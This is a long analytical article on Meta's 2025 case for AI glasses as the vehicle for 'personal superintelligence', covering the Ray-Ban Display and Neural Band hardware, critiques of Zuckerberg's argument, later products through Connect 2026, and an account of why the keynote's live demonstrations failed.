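# Meta Connect 2025: Zuckerberg's case for AI glasses as the way to deliver personal superintelligence

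## Meta's turn to superintelligence and the argument for glasses

Meta Connect is the yearly conference where Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, shows its new devices and software. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, opened the 2025 conference on 17 September at the company's campus in Menlo Park, California. He spent much of the keynote on what Meta calls AI glasses, which are ordinary-looking frames with cameras, microphones, speakers and an AI assistant. He announced three new models. The most expensive, the $799 Meta Ray-Ban Display, also has a small screen in one lens and comes with a wristband that controls it. Two live demonstrations failed, which distracted from the launch.

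Zuckerberg tied these products to a much larger ambition. "Our goal is to build great looking glasses that deliver personal superintelligence", he said near the start, as quoted by the investor and writer M.G. Siegler in *Meta Reframes Their Reality*. The goal also included "a feeling of presence" from realistic holograms. Zuckerberg called this combination the metaverse, the idea of immersive virtual worlds for which the company had renamed itself four years earlier.

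Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual domain. Personal superintelligence is Zuckerberg's term for a very capable AI that knows one person's context and goals and serves that person. Meta often uses both terms more loosely, and much of the dispute over the keynote is about how loosely it uses them.

### From Llama 4 to a superintelligence lab

In early 2025 Meta's AI work was based on Llama, its family of language models. Meta released Llama with open weights, which it calls "open source", publishing the models' learned parameters so that others could download, run and modify them. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and disappointed people both inside and outside the company. Just after the keynote, Zuckerberg told Rowan Cheung of the newsletter The Rundown AI that Llama 4 improved on Llama 3 in many ways but "was not on the trajectory that I thought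 it needed to be on", because Meta wanted to do leading work and not just beat its own last model. The Singju Post's *AI Glasses, Superintelligence, Neural Control, and More* (2025) is a transcript of the interview.

So Zuckerberg rebuilt Meta's AI organisation. Meta struck a $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, that brought Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to Meta to lead the new effort. According to *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025), Meta also made offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars to researchers at OpenAI, Google, Apple and Anthropic. On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg told staff about the resulting division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained. The division combined Meta's existing AI research and product teams with a new lab to build the next generation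 of models. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub, joined to run AI products and applied research, and Shengjia Zhao became chief scientist.

Zuckerberg described the new lab to Cheung as a deliberately small group of 50 to 100 people who could hold the whole project in their heads, with no deadlines from above and no layers of non-technical managers. The slogan "personal superintelligence for everyone" had already appeared in the June memo.

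A month later, on 30 July, he explained the slogan in a public letter of about a page, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He claimed that Meta's AI systems had started to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". Two hundred years ago, he wrote, 90% of people were farmers growing food to survive, and technology has since freed most of humanity to choose their own pursuits. He argued that superintelligence should continue this by helping each person reach their own goals, try new things and "be a better friend". He contrasted this with the aims of others in the industry, who he said want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which "humanity will live on a dole of its output".

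He named no lab that holds this view, and it is a harsh summary of what the rivals' leaders were saying. In Goldman's list, Sam Altman of OpenAI talked about human flourishing and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about unlocking the secrets of the universe. But the contrast was clearly useful to Meta, and Zuckerberg repeated it on stage in September, saying that AI should serve people and do more than sit in a data centre "automating large parts of society". Siegler took this as a criticism of OpenAI and probably Google. Meta was still making the same contrast the following summer, in a video ad that accused unnamed people of spreading gloom about AI, as Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) reported.

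### The argument for glasses

Zuckerberg made parts of the case for glasses in the letter, the keynote and the Cheung interview, which has the most detailed version. None of them contains the full argument, which goes roughly like this.

The argument for glasses starts with how much an AI knows about its user. Zuckerberg wrote in the letter that the most useful AI by far will be one that "knows us deeply" and can help with whatever we are trying to do. This seems plausible. If you promise a colleague over lunch that you will send her a document, an assistant that heard the promise can remind you of it. One that only reads what you type would need you to remember the promise and type it in.

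In the letter, Zuckerberg predicted that personal devices like glasses "will become our primary computing devices" because they can take in what the wearer sees and hears. He told Cheung that glasses are the only device that can see what the wearer sees, hear what the wearer hears, talk to the wearer throughout the day and generate an interface in the wearer's field of view, though he granted that a phone, a watch or a pair of earbuds can each do some of this. Meta (2025) made nearly the same claim in its written recap of the keynote, but left out the visual interface.

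The second argument for glasses is about the wearer's attention, and it doesn't depend on the first, which was about the AI's inputs. According to Sherwood News, Zuckerberg said on stage that glasses are the "ideal form factor" for personal superintelligence, since a wearer can get AI help with communication, memory and the senses and still "stay present in the moment". He thought technology should help and then get out of the way, and that "we lost it a little bit with phones".

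Zuckerberg told Cheung that between one and two billion people already wear glasses to correct their vision. He asked whether there was any world in which AI glasses would not replace all of those within five to seven years, and compared the moment to the arrival of the iPhone, when everyone still had flip phones.

The last step in Zuckerberg's argument is that Meta does not need to wait for the AI to be ready. It can "build in the sensors first", choosing the ones it expects the AI to need over the next couple of years, and release the software later. His example was Conversation Focus, a feature that amplifies the voice of the person in front of you in a noisy room, which Meta was about to add to glasses it had already sold. He said this would lead to an assistant that can stay on all day if the wearer wants, think about the wearer's conversations, come back with things worth knowing, and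 generate whatever interface is needed from scratch. He guessed that this was two or three years away.

Meta condensed much of this into three design principles. The first is that the product must be good glasses before anything else. Zuckerberg told Cheung that people spend most of the day neither taking photos nor asking questions, so they will only keep the glasses on if they are light, comfortable and good-looking. The second is that the technology should not distract the wearer. A message should disappear once it has been read, and designers should not add animations just because they look cool.

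The third principle is "take superintelligence seriously", a phrase already in use across the company. On the July earnings call, transcribed in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg explained it as the belief that superintelligence would reshape all of Meta's systems within a few years. For glasses, the principle is fairly modest. It means that the hardware should get better through software updates as the AI improves.

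On the same call, an analyst asked whether glasses would replace smartphones, and Zuckerberg's answer became the most quoted line of the campaign. He said that he wears contact lenses and would be at a cognitive disadvantage without corrected vision, and that in future people without AI glasses would probably be at a "pretty significant cognitive disadvantage" compared with the people they work with or compete against. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *Mark Zuckerberg says anyone not wearing AI glasses in the future*, applied this to everyone without the glasses. But Zuckerberg had referred to people without AI glasses "or some way to interact with AI", which could be a phone. With that qualification, his remark is a prediction that AI will matter a lot at work, and it gives no particular reason to buy glasses.

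### Is this superintelligence?

Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*, published in the week of the letter, doubted that Zuckerberg understood superintelligence. It argued that if software could exceed human cognition in every domain, the consequences would include the automation of all labour and much faster science, and the world would soon look like science fiction. Other AI executives talk about curing cancer or colonising Mars when asked what superintelligence could do, while Zuckerberg "offers us smart glasses". The newsletter also found a contradiction in the letter, in which Zuckerberg promised abundance while distancing himself from automation, because it is hard to see where the abundance would come from without automating work. Goldman made the complaint about ambition more gently, asking whether Meta shouldn't "at least nod to, say, curing cancer". Tech Policy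 Press thought "superintelligence" was mostly a new label for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's older term for AI that can match people at most tasks.

Transformer printed replies from some people who said that Zuckerberg understood the technology perfectly well but was playing it down for marketing reasons and to keep investors calm. It also quoted Max Kesin, who works on machine learning at Meta, as saying that Zuckerberg was "more interesting/thoughtful internally". The newsletter was not convinced, because Zuckerberg had sounded much the same on podcasts with people who take superintelligence seriously and had been dismissing talk of its dangers since at least 2014.

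The July earnings call partly supports Kesin. Speaking to analysts on the day of the letter, Zuckerberg defined superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". He said it would have to learn to improve itself, since Meta was trying to build something "fundamentally smarter than people", and that this would have very broad implications for society. This is the standard idea of superintelligence. But his example of self-improvement already under way was a set of AI agents, built on Llama 4, that were helping to improve the Facebook algorithm. So the charge that he doesn't know what the word means looks too strong, though Kesin seems right that the future in the letter doesn't follow from it. An AI better than people at everything would do much more than help you be a better friend, and Zuckerberg said little about what else it would do.

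A year later, Zuckerberg said more in a long essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026). He wrote about new drugs, scientific discovery and the danger of a single self-improving AI that outgrows everyone else. His personal examples were still about everyday life, and Osmonbekov (2026) described an assistant that is in the room while you sleep, lift weights and bake cookies with your daughter.

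Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, raised a different objection. In a post that Futurism quoted, he wrote that Zuckerberg seemed to think it mattered whether Meta directs superintelligence towards automating work, and called this "not correct". He argued that if everyone gets personal superintelligence, business owners get it too, and they "will personally choose to automate others' work, if they can". Futurism added that if Meta stopped its AI from doing this, a competitor would sell one that would automate work.

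This seems to be the most damaging objection to the letter, because it applies even if Meta's plan succeeds exactly as stated. The contrast with rival labs depended entirely on who directs the AI. Adler argues that giving individuals control changes who decides to automate but leaves the result much the same.

Zuckerberg gave his fullest answer in the August 2026 essay. He argued that computing power will always be finite, so using it for one thing means giving up another. If people can use AI to invent very valuable new things, he wrote, it will make more sense to use computing power for that than for automating existing jobs. He expected companies to become smaller and more numerous, and employment to grow over time. He also thought people's abilities might grow at least as fast as automation, and cited "recent statistics" for this but did not provide them.

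The point about finite computing power addresses Adler's argument, since it gives business owners their own reason not to automate. Whether it works depends on prices. In the same essay, Zuckerberg said that Meta would auction extra computing power so that capacity goes to whatever people find most valuable. An employer who can save a salary may be willing to bid high. And when he wrote that the transition would be much harder if the labs focused on automating knowledge work took the lead, he again assumed that the outcome depends on what the labs intend, which Adler had rejected. Meta's own job cuts are weak evidence for Adler. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* noted the irony that Zuckerberg had cut 8,000 jobs earlier that year as Meta pivoted to AI, but a company can cut staff to pay for data centres as well as because software now does the work.

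### Would a phone do?

None of the steps in the case for glasses requires superintelligence. An assistant of ordinary ability is more useful if it can see the broken bicycle you are asking about. The points about how many people wear glasses and the plan to put sensors in first also apply to an ordinary assistant. If these steps hold, they support a context-aware assistant that you wear on your face. Superintelligence enters the case only with the third design principle, as a promise about later updates, and a software update can bring a better model to a phone just as easily.

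Meta's later statements fit this reading. In *Save the Date*, which announced the dates of its 2026 conference, Meta called its AI model Muse Spark "the first step toward personal superintelligence". Meta launched Muse Spark after Connect 2025, so by that description the glasses of September 2025 went on sale before the first step.

A phone and a pair of earbuds could do much of what Zuckerberg described. Earbuds can listen and speak all day, and the phone has a camera, a screen and far more room for a battery. But glasses have a camera that already points where you are looking while your hands are busy, and they can show you something without your reaching into a pocket. Those are real advantages for a cook, a cyclist or someone who is blind. Meta's recap mentions blind veterans who use the glasses to find things in a room and read food labels. That may be the best evidence for glasses in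 any of Meta's material, though it has little to do with superintelligence.

The products also did not yet match the claim that only glasses do everything. Of the three models Zuckerberg announced, only the Display could show the wearer an image. Live AI, the mode that gives the assistant a continuous view from the glasses, ran for "an hour or two" according to Meta, well short of the all-day companion he described.

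The point about attention is even weaker. Zuckerberg told Cheung that he designed the Display mainly with sending messages in mind, and that he looked forward to texting other people during face-to-face conversations, as he already does on Zoom. He thinks this lets him stay present because he doesn't have to take out a phone. The person he is talking to may disagree. In Engadget's *Meta Connect 2025 live updates* (2025), one reporter was "not really sure" that a digital overlay in front of loved ones would help as much as Zuckerberg believed.

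A billion or more people wear glasses, so people will put up with frames on their faces, but that doesn't mean they want cameras and microphones in those frames. People who wear contact lenses, as Zuckerberg does, have already gone to some trouble to avoid frames.

Siegler had a simpler explanation for why Meta settled on glasses. Apple and Google control the smartphone, and glasses are the one kind of device where Meta has had some success, so to him the theory looked "backed into". That motive doesn't make Meta's argument wrong, and Siegler, who wears glasses full time, said he hoped Zuckerberg was right. But he expected glasses to play a part in computing while the phone kept the main role. Zuckerberg's forecast was closer to this than the keynote might suggest. He told Cheung he would be surprised if people got rid of their phones in the next five years, though he expected them to leave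 their phones in their pockets more often. By August 2026 he was also giving glasses a smaller role in his writing. In the letter he had said they would become our primary computing devices, but in the new essay he wrote that people would reach their AI agent "through any device, including your glasses".

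## How the Display glasses and the Neural Band work, and what followed

The Meta Ray-Ban Display was the product at Connect 2025 closest to the device Zuckerberg argued for. It has a screen, and the wearer can control it from the wristband without speaking or touching the frame. The two other new models, the $379 Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 2) and the $499 Oakley Meta Vanguard for sport, have no screen.

### The screen

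A miniature projector sends light into the right lens, where a transparent layer called a waveguide carries it by internal reflection and directs it into the eye. The wearer sees a small translucent picture slightly to the right of centre. It disappears after a few seconds if the wearer isn't using it.

Meta (2025) put the sharpness at 42 pixels per degree of the wearer's view. The maximum brightness is 5,000 nits, which Meta said was enough for bright, sunny days. Zuckerberg didn't give the size of the picture on stage, and one of Engadget's reporters guessed that it was "on the smaller side". UploadVR's *Meta Ray-Ban Display Is Official & Includes Meta Neural Band For $800* gives it as 600 by 600 pixels, with a field of view of around 20 degrees. These numbers match Meta's 42 pixels per degree if the 20 degrees are measured diagonally. The picture would then be about 14 degrees wide, roughly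 the size of a 15-centimetre square at arm's length. The small picture helps explain the sharpness, since a VR headset has to spread its pixels over a much wider view.

UploadVR said of the Display that "this is not AR". In augmented reality, digital objects appear to stay in place in the room, but the Display's picture is fixed in the wearer's view and moves with the head. Zuckerberg likewise told Cheung that because only one eye gets an image, the product is "not putting 3D objects in the world". He expected a consumer version of Orion, the more expensive prototype that Meta showed in 2024, to do that. So the Display could not provide the realistic holograms that he had named at the start of the keynote as half of Meta's goal.

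The display can show text messages, short videos, photos, step-by-step answers from Meta AI, a camera viewfinder and video calls. It can also caption what someone is saying to you, translate some languages, and show a map with walking directions, which worked in 28 cities at launch.

Meta advertised these directions as "phone-free", meaning that the phone can stay in your pocket. The Display still needs a connection to one, as Thurrott's *Meta Announces New Ray-Ban Display AI Glasses With Neural Band* pointed out. Messages and calls also need the internet. Meta did not specify in its launch posts where the AI runs, but the models behind Meta AI need far more memory and power than a pair of glasses can provide, so questions to the assistant almost certainly go to remote servers.

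The screen makes the glasses less comfortable. According to UploadVR, the Display weighs 69 grams, compared with 52 for the ordinary Ray-Ban Meta and 45 for the same frames with no electronics, and it is noticeably bulkier. It also supports prescriptions only from −4 to +4. The added bulk and limited prescription range are awkward for Meta, because its first principle is that the product must be good glasses and its market is people who need glasses to see.

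### How the wristband reads muscles

The Neural Band measures the electrical activity of muscles through the skin, a technique called surface electromyography (sEMG). According to The Singju Post, Zuckerberg told Cheung that the band lets you "send signals from your brain", which makes it sound as if it reads thoughts.

When you decide to pinch your finger and thumb together, your brain sends a command down the spinal cord to motor neurons, the nerve cells that drive the muscles. Each motor neuron connects to its own group of muscle fibres, which produce a brief electrical pulse and contract when the neuron fires. The pulses from many groups add up and spread through the tissue to the skin, where sensors in the band detect them as a small, rapidly changing voltage.

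A trained model then infers what the hand was doing. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes how Meta's researchers did this with a research version of the band, which has 48 electrode pins that yield 16 channels of signal and takes 2,000 readings a second. To recognise gestures, they used a neural network whose first layer detects short patterns resembling the pulses of individual groups of muscle fibres. Later layers combine these patterns over time, and the network outputs a probability for each gesture. Handwriting is harder because identifying a letter requires more context, so the researchers used a conformer, a type of network from speech recognition.

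Meta says the retail band processes all the raw muscle data on the wrist. The band sends the glasses only the result, such as a "click".

The band picks up the brain's commands only after they have reached the muscles. If you imagine writing a letter while your arm stays relaxed, the band has nothing to measure. Zuckerberg was closer to the truth when he said that "you don't actually have to move", because muscles can tense against each other without visible movement. The name "neural" is defensible, since the pulses in the muscle follow directly from the firing of motor neurons, but it's easy to take it to mean that the band reads the brain itself.

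### What the Nature paper found

Kaifosh and Reardon's paper appeared online in Nature in July 2025, two months before the keynote. It mainly addresses the problem that muscle signals differ a lot from person to person. The researchers trained a separate gesture model for each of 100 people, and 98% of them got better results with their own model than with any of the other 99. Even one person's signals change when they put the band back on in a slightly different position.

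The researchers solved this by training on data from many more people, between 162 and 6,627 depending on the task. Errors fell steadily as the number of people grew. The researchers then tested the models on new people who had no meaningful experience with the task.

Seventeen people moved a cursor by bending the wrist. They took a median of 1.51 seconds to reach a target, compared with 0.68 seconds on a MacBook trackpad. Twenty-four people navigated a grid with thumb swipes, taps and pinches, completing 0.88 gestures a second, compared with 1.45 for a different group using a game controller. Twenty people wrote phrases with their fingers together, as though holding a pen, at a median of 20.9 words per minute. All of them finished every trial, although some needed coaching, such as advice to "write more continuously".

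These are good results for a device that needs no calibration, but the older method performed better in each comparison. Kaifosh and Reardon argue that lower performance may be acceptable where a trackpad or controller would be impractical, such as while walking down the street. That seems right for swiping through a menu, but for writing, the alternative is the phone people already carry.

They also tested how much a handwriting model improves when it adapts to one person. They retrained the general model separately for each of 40 new people, using additional writing samples from that person. Twenty minutes of samples reduced the median error rate on recorded data by 16%. When they compared each person's results before and after on their best model, the median improvement was only about 8%, and 12% of people did not improve at all. The people with the most errors to begin with tended to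 improve the most.

Zuckerberg expects adaptation to do much more. He told Cheung that the band will learn how you make a J or a W, and that you will "co-evolve" with it until you barely move your hand. The paper provides some evidence that a decoder can adapt to its wearer. But the researchers already knew the correct text for the participants' writing samples, while a band in everyday use would have to learn mostly from what people happened to write and correct.

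Meta says it developed the retail band with data from nearly 200,000 people, about 30 times as many as the largest group in the paper. The retail band may well perform better than the research version as a result, but the launch posts didn't include its speed or error rate.

Meta also suggested that the band could help people with spinal cord injuries, tremors or missing fingers. The researchers wrote more cautiously that it was unclear whether models trained on able-bodied people would work for these groups, though early work looked promising. In January 2026, *CES 2026* (Jaloza, 2026) announced a project with the University of Utah to test this with people who have muscular dystrophy, ALS or the effects of a stroke.

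### Thirty words a minute

On stage, Zuckerberg said he had reached about 30 words per minute with the band, which is over 40% faster than the median newcomer in the paper.

| Method | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Phone keyboard, cited by Kaifosh and Reardon | 36 |
| Zuckerberg with the Neural Band, reported by Engadget | about 30 |
| Finger on a surface with no decoder, 75 people | 25.1 |
| Research band, 20 newcomers | 20.9 |

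His number is also higher than the 25.1 words per minute at which people wrote similar phrases with a finger and no decoder. So he was either writing unusually fast or getting help from software that corrects and completes words. Both are possible, since he had practised a great deal and told Cheung that his writing is slow mainly when he makes a mistake that autocorrect doesn't fix.

The paper's 20.9 words per minute is probably closer to what a new owner would manage on the first day, and Zuckerberg's 30 to what an enthusiast can reach. In practice the difference is modest. A ten-word reply would take about 29 seconds at the newcomers' speed, 20 seconds at Zuckerberg's and 17 on a phone. Zuckerberg was most excited about writing while a friend is talking to you, and even 20 seconds is a long time to do that.

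The first buyers couldn't enter text by handwriting. At launch Meta promised the feature "in the near future", and in January 2026 it started offering it to US owners in its Early Access programme. It worked only in English, for messages on WhatsApp and Messenger.

### Live AI and Zuckerberg's forecasts

Meta's assistant normally requires a wake phrase before each request. In Live AI, the camera gives the assistant a continuous view, and the wearer can keep talking without repeating the phrase. Someone who is cooking can ask what to do next, and the assistant can take into account what is already in the bowl. A keynote video showed a man looking over plans for a surfboard and getting suggestions as he went.

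Live AI can run for only an hour or two, mostly because it uses a lot of energy to keep the camera, microphones and wireless connection running. Meta advertised up to eight hours of mixed use for the Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 2) and six for the Display, but the glasses are doing very little for much of that time. Meta called all-day AI a technical challenge and said it was working on it.

Zuckerberg guessed that an all-day assistant was two or three years away, which means between late 2027 and late 2028. To last through a 16-hour day, Live AI would have to run for at least eight times as long as it did in 2025. The Gen 2 had up to twice the battery life of the model from two years earlier, and three more doublings at that pace would take about six years. This estimate is crude, and Meta could save a lot of energy by using the camera only when something changes. But Zuckerberg justified his guess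 by saying that AI milestones keep arriving sooner than expected, and better AI models won't solve the battery problem by themselves.

Zuckerberg also forecast that AI glasses would replace ordinary ones within five to seven years, or by 2030 to 2032. Moving one to two billion people to AI glasses in that time would mean roughly 140 to 400 million new wearers a year. The timetable isn't impossible, since people replace their glasses every few years. But it would require cheap models that work with almost every prescription, and the Display was neither cheap nor suitable for everyone.

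### Reviews, sales and availability

Early impressions of the hardware were fairly good. One of Engadget's reporters had tried a similar wristband with Orion in 2024 and found it "surprisingly natural and easy to use", though not perfect. Cheung told Zuckerberg that the Display had far more uses than he had expected. Both based their impressions on short trials that Meta had arranged, which are weak evidence about daily use. UploadVR wanted to test a pair before accepting the six-hour battery claim.

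The Display was hard to get. US sales began on 30 September 2025, when most shops were already booked for demonstrations until mid-October. Meta sold the glasses only in a limited number of shops, not online, according to Engadget's *Meta has delayed the international rollout of its display glasses* (2026). In January Meta paused the launch in Canada, France, Italy and the UK, which it had planned for early 2026. It cited "unprecedented demand", waiting lists that stretched well into the year and "extremely limited inventory". Fortune (2026) took the view that Meta had not worked out its supply chain. In April the UK still had no release date, according to The Independent's *Where the heck are our smart glasses, Meta?* (2026). Meta did not announce new markets until September, when it named five for that autumn, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta Ray-Ban Display getting feature updates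 including holographic avatar support*.

A product can have a waiting list simply because the company made very few. Meta didn't say in its January announcement how many pairs it had made or sold, so the shortage is weak evidence of how popular display glasses would be if anyone could buy them. The cheaper glasses without a screen, which Fortune called a "smash success", are better evidence of demand.

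Meta added to that cheaper range in June 2026 with Meta Glasses, which start at $299. Meta said they were its first glasses to launch with an assistant running on Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. It also brought the model to existing Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses in the US and Canada. That update counts in Zuckerberg's favour, because he had promised to build in the sensors first and improve the software later.

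### Muse and the keychain

By Connect 2026, on 23 September, Meta had a new main product, an AI agent called Muse that was less than a month old. Muse carries out tasks for its user as well as answering questions. People can connect it to their email, bank accounts and other services and ask it to fill in forms, book tables or pay bills. Zuckerberg called it "the centerpiece of our vision" and said he expected it to grow into the personal superintelligence that billions of people would use.

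Zuckerberg said on stage that "millions" had tried it. *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), based on reporting by the newsletter Platformer, compared this with a report from the day before of just over 500,000 users in the first week. Meta's social network Threads had reached 100 million users in five days. The comparison is a little unfair, because connecting an agent to your bank account takes more trust than opening a social media account, but billions of users were clearly a long way off.

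AsiaOne's *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (2026) also described a slimmer third-generation Ray-Ban Meta with longer battery life, starting at $449, and better cycling and transit directions for the Display. Another update, due in the US later in the year, would turn supported glasses into an over-the-counter hearing aid for $150. It builds on Conversation Focus, Zuckerberg's example of adding software to sensors that people already own. For someone with mild hearing loss, this could be a better reason to wear the glasses than anything Muse does.

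Meta also announced VR Glasses for 2027 that weigh about 100 grams and cost $1,300. Horaczek (2026) explained in *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses* that the processor, battery and storage are in a separate puck that clips to a pocket. Moving the heavy parts off the face is a sensible way to make glasses lighter, but the wearer has to carry another device, and Meta still promised only three hours of battery life.

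The Muse Charm was the most surprising product for anyone who had followed the 2025 pitch. The palm-sized device has a screen, is meant to hang like a keychain, and lets people use Muse without a phone, a computer or glasses. Ubergizmo's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) compared its size to an Apple Watch. Zuckerberg said it would contain the "whole Muse experience" and arrive in time for the December holidays.

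A year earlier, Zuckerberg's case had depended on what only glasses can do. The Charm weakens that case because it hangs from a bag or sits in a hand, so it can't follow the wearer's gaze. Meta's new $349 Ray-Ban Meta Audio also weakens it, because the glasses have no screen, can't record video, and do much the same job as earbuds.

Selling a keychain doesn't prove that glasses are a bad idea, because a company can think one device is best while offering others to people who will never wear it. Zuckerberg still said that Meta was focused on building "the best devices for personal superintelligence", and glasses could be the best of them. The Charm would also give Meta another way to reach people without going through Apple's or Google's phones, which was the reason Siegler gave for its interest in glasses.

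Muse is a bigger problem for the argument. To pay a bill or book a table, an agent needs access to your accounts and calendar, and seeing your surroundings adds very little. Zuckerberg had presented glasses as the way for an AI to get to know you, but much of Muse's information about you comes from services that people already use on their phones. Glasses would still help with tasks that depend on what is in front of you, such as repairing a bicycle or reading a label. But Meta did not make those tasks central to its vision, and in September it was still working on bringing Muse to the glasses.

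## Why the live demonstrations failed

At Connect 2025, Zuckerberg gave live demonstrations of an assistant that sees what you are doing and a screen that saves you from taking out your phone. Both failed, and the explanation he gave on stage turned out to be wrong.

### A steak sauce and a video call

The first failure involved Live AI, the assistant's continuous-view mode. Jack Mancuso, a chef who makes cooking videos, wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses in a kitchen elsewhere on Meta's campus while the audience watched him on a screen. Zuckerberg suggested he make a Korean-inspired steak sauce.

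Mediaite's *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Live Demo Implodes During Keynote at Meta Conference* has a transcript of what followed. Mancuso said "Hey Meta, start Live AI". After four seconds the assistant greeted him and complimented him on his soy sauce and other ingredients. He asked for help with the sauce. The assistant had begun to list possible ingredients when he interrupted to ask what to do first.

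Nothing happened for five seconds. Mancuso asked again, and the assistant told him that he had already combined the base ingredients and should now grate a pear. *Mark Zuckerberg Humiliated as AI Glasses Debut Fails* (Tangermann, 2025) pointed out that the glass bowl in front of him was empty and untouched. When he asked a third time, the audience laughed and the assistant gave much the same answer. Mancuso said the Wi-Fi might be "messed up". Zuckerberg agreed, joking that a company can work on a technology for years and then have the Wi-Fi fail on the day.

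Later, wearing the Display glasses and the Neural Band, Zuckerberg tried to answer a WhatsApp video call from Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. The ringtone played and the assistant announced the call, but he couldn't pick it up. He failed four times according to UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025), and five according to Sherwood News' *Meta virtual reality conference bloopers* (2025). He said "I keep on messing this up" and then "I don't know what to tell you guys", and Bosworth walked on stage instead.

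Some of the live demonstrations worked, although Boing Boing's *Zuckerberg's Meta AI glasses repeatedly fail live demo, embarrass him onstage* (2025) claimed that they all failed. The keynote opened with what looked like a live view through Zuckerberg's glasses as he walked to the stage, with messages arriving on the display. He then wrote replies using the wristband. After the failed call, Engadget's reporter wrote "at least that worked!" when Zuckerberg turned up some music by twisting an invisible dial.

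The audience saw the screen and the wristband do several things live, but they never saw a successful live demonstration of Live AI. Its other appearance, the surfboard video, was prerecorded.

### What Bosworth said went wrong

Wi-Fi trouble was a plausible cause because crowded launch events strain wireless networks. Road to VR's *Why Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Failed on Stage at Connect* notes that Steve Jobs told the audience at the 2010 iPhone 4 launch to turn off their Wi-Fi. But one of Engadget's reporters had found the Wi-Fi at Connect working before the show. The failed call also doesn't look like a network problem, since it reached the glasses and rang.

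Bosworth soon gave a different account in a question-and-answer session on Instagram. He said of the cooking demonstration that "We DDoS'd ourselves", as TechRadar's *We DDoS'd ourselves* (2025) reported. In a denial-of-service attack, someone sends a server so many requests that it can't answer the legitimate ones. The attack is "distributed", which gives the first D in DDoS, when the requests come from many machines at once. Here there was no attacker, and the requests came from Meta's own glasses:

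1. Before the keynote, Meta routed Live AI traffic from the building's Wi-Fi access points to a development server, which it hoped would isolate the demonstration.
2. Meta rehearsed with far fewer glasses in the building, and everything went smoothly.
3. During the keynote, the loudspeakers broadcast Mancuso's wake phrase to the whole venue.
4. Ray-Ban Meta glasses throughout the building started Live AI.
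5. All of their traffic went to the same development server and overloaded it.

Jake Steinerman, who works with outside developers at Meta, gave the same explanation on X. Road to VR was surprised that enough people had been wearing the glasses to cause this. But Engadget's reporter had written before the keynote that there were "many, many, many pairs" in the audience, which supports Bosworth's explanation because the report came before the failures. Starting Live AI by accident also creates a heavy load, because each pair of glasses keeps sending video until the session ends.

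Bosworth blamed the failed call on a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on the exact timing of two processes that share the same data. His account of it goes like this:

1. The display went to sleep.
2. At that instant, the notification of his call arrived.
3. Zuckerberg woke the display, but the software didn't give him the option to answer.
4. The fault persisted, so the later calls failed too.

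The Ghost Howls' *Ray-Ban Meta Display review* (2025) explained that the display is supposed to go to sleep, partly to save the battery. The bug was in how the software then handled the notification. One part of the software may have found the display on and sent the notification there while another part was switching the display off. The software might then have recorded the notification as shown and not shown it again. Bosworth didn't describe the code in this detail, but a fault of this kind would explain why waking the display didn't help.

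He said Meta had tested video calls "a hundred times" without encountering the bug, and that it had since fixed it. If he meant that number literally and the bug affected one call in a hundred, there was still about a 37% chance that testing would miss it. A customer who took one video call a day would run into such a bug roughly every three months.

### The empty bowl

An overloaded server drops requests or answers them late, which explains the long silences. Overload alone doesn't explain why an answer that did arrive was confidently wrong about the bowl. Bosworth didn't address this, and Meta doesn't appear to have done so since.

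UploadVR offered two conjectures, with no direct evidence for either. The charitable one was that the failing server had started sending stored answers from a rehearsal, in which Mancuso would have mixed the ingredients by that point. The other was that Meta had partly faked the demonstration, perhaps by giving the assistant the steps in advance.

The wording of the replies counts slightly against stored answers. In Mediaite's transcript, the assistant first told Mancuso to grate "a pear", then to grate "the pear" and gently combine it with the sauce. A server repeating one stored answer would have used the same words both times. The replies look more like the output of a model that had access to its first reply. A script is harder to rule out, because a model working from one could still vary its wording. But UploadVR's reporter had used Live AI in the US and found that it worked as described,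 so Meta had less reason to fake the demonstration.

It's also possible that the model just made a mistake. *Mark Zuckerberg Demonstrates That His AI Smart Glasses Suck And Don’t Work* (Defector, 2025) said the assistant had "hallucinated" the sauce, meaning that it had confidently stated something false, as language models sometimes do. Mancuso had interrupted the assistant while it was listing ingredients. A voice assistant can compose a reply faster than it speaks, so this one may have moved on to the next step as if it had already read out the whole recipe. The overload could have made things worse by stopping new images from arriving. The assistant mentioned the soy sauce, so it seems to have seen the kitchen at the start, but without new images it would have had to guess what was in the bowl.

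This is also conjecture, but it assumes only the overload that Bosworth described and a common weakness of language models. If it's right, the assistant should have told Mancuso that it couldn't see the bowl. Mancuso could look down and see the error, but a blind person using the glasses to cook would have had more trouble noticing it.

### Did the product fail?

"It really was a demo fail and not a product failure", Bosworth said, as quoted in Quartz's *Meta’s Connect demo was supposed to be "legendary"*. That is a fair description of the server problem, because someone using the glasses at home doesn't share a development server with a conference audience.

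The failed call was a product failure, although the bug may have been rare and Meta may have fixed it quickly. The bug was in the software of a product that was due in shops 13 days later, and Zuckerberg had told the audience, "This isn't a prototype". Bosworth called it "a never-before-seen bug in a new product".

The wake phrase is also a problem with the product itself. Mancuso's voice could activate other people's glasses because they didn't check who was speaking. According to UploadVR, Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri can limit sensitive commands to a voice they recognise, but Meta AI had no such feature. Road to VR thought Meta should have anticipated this, since television adverts have been setting off smart speakers for years.

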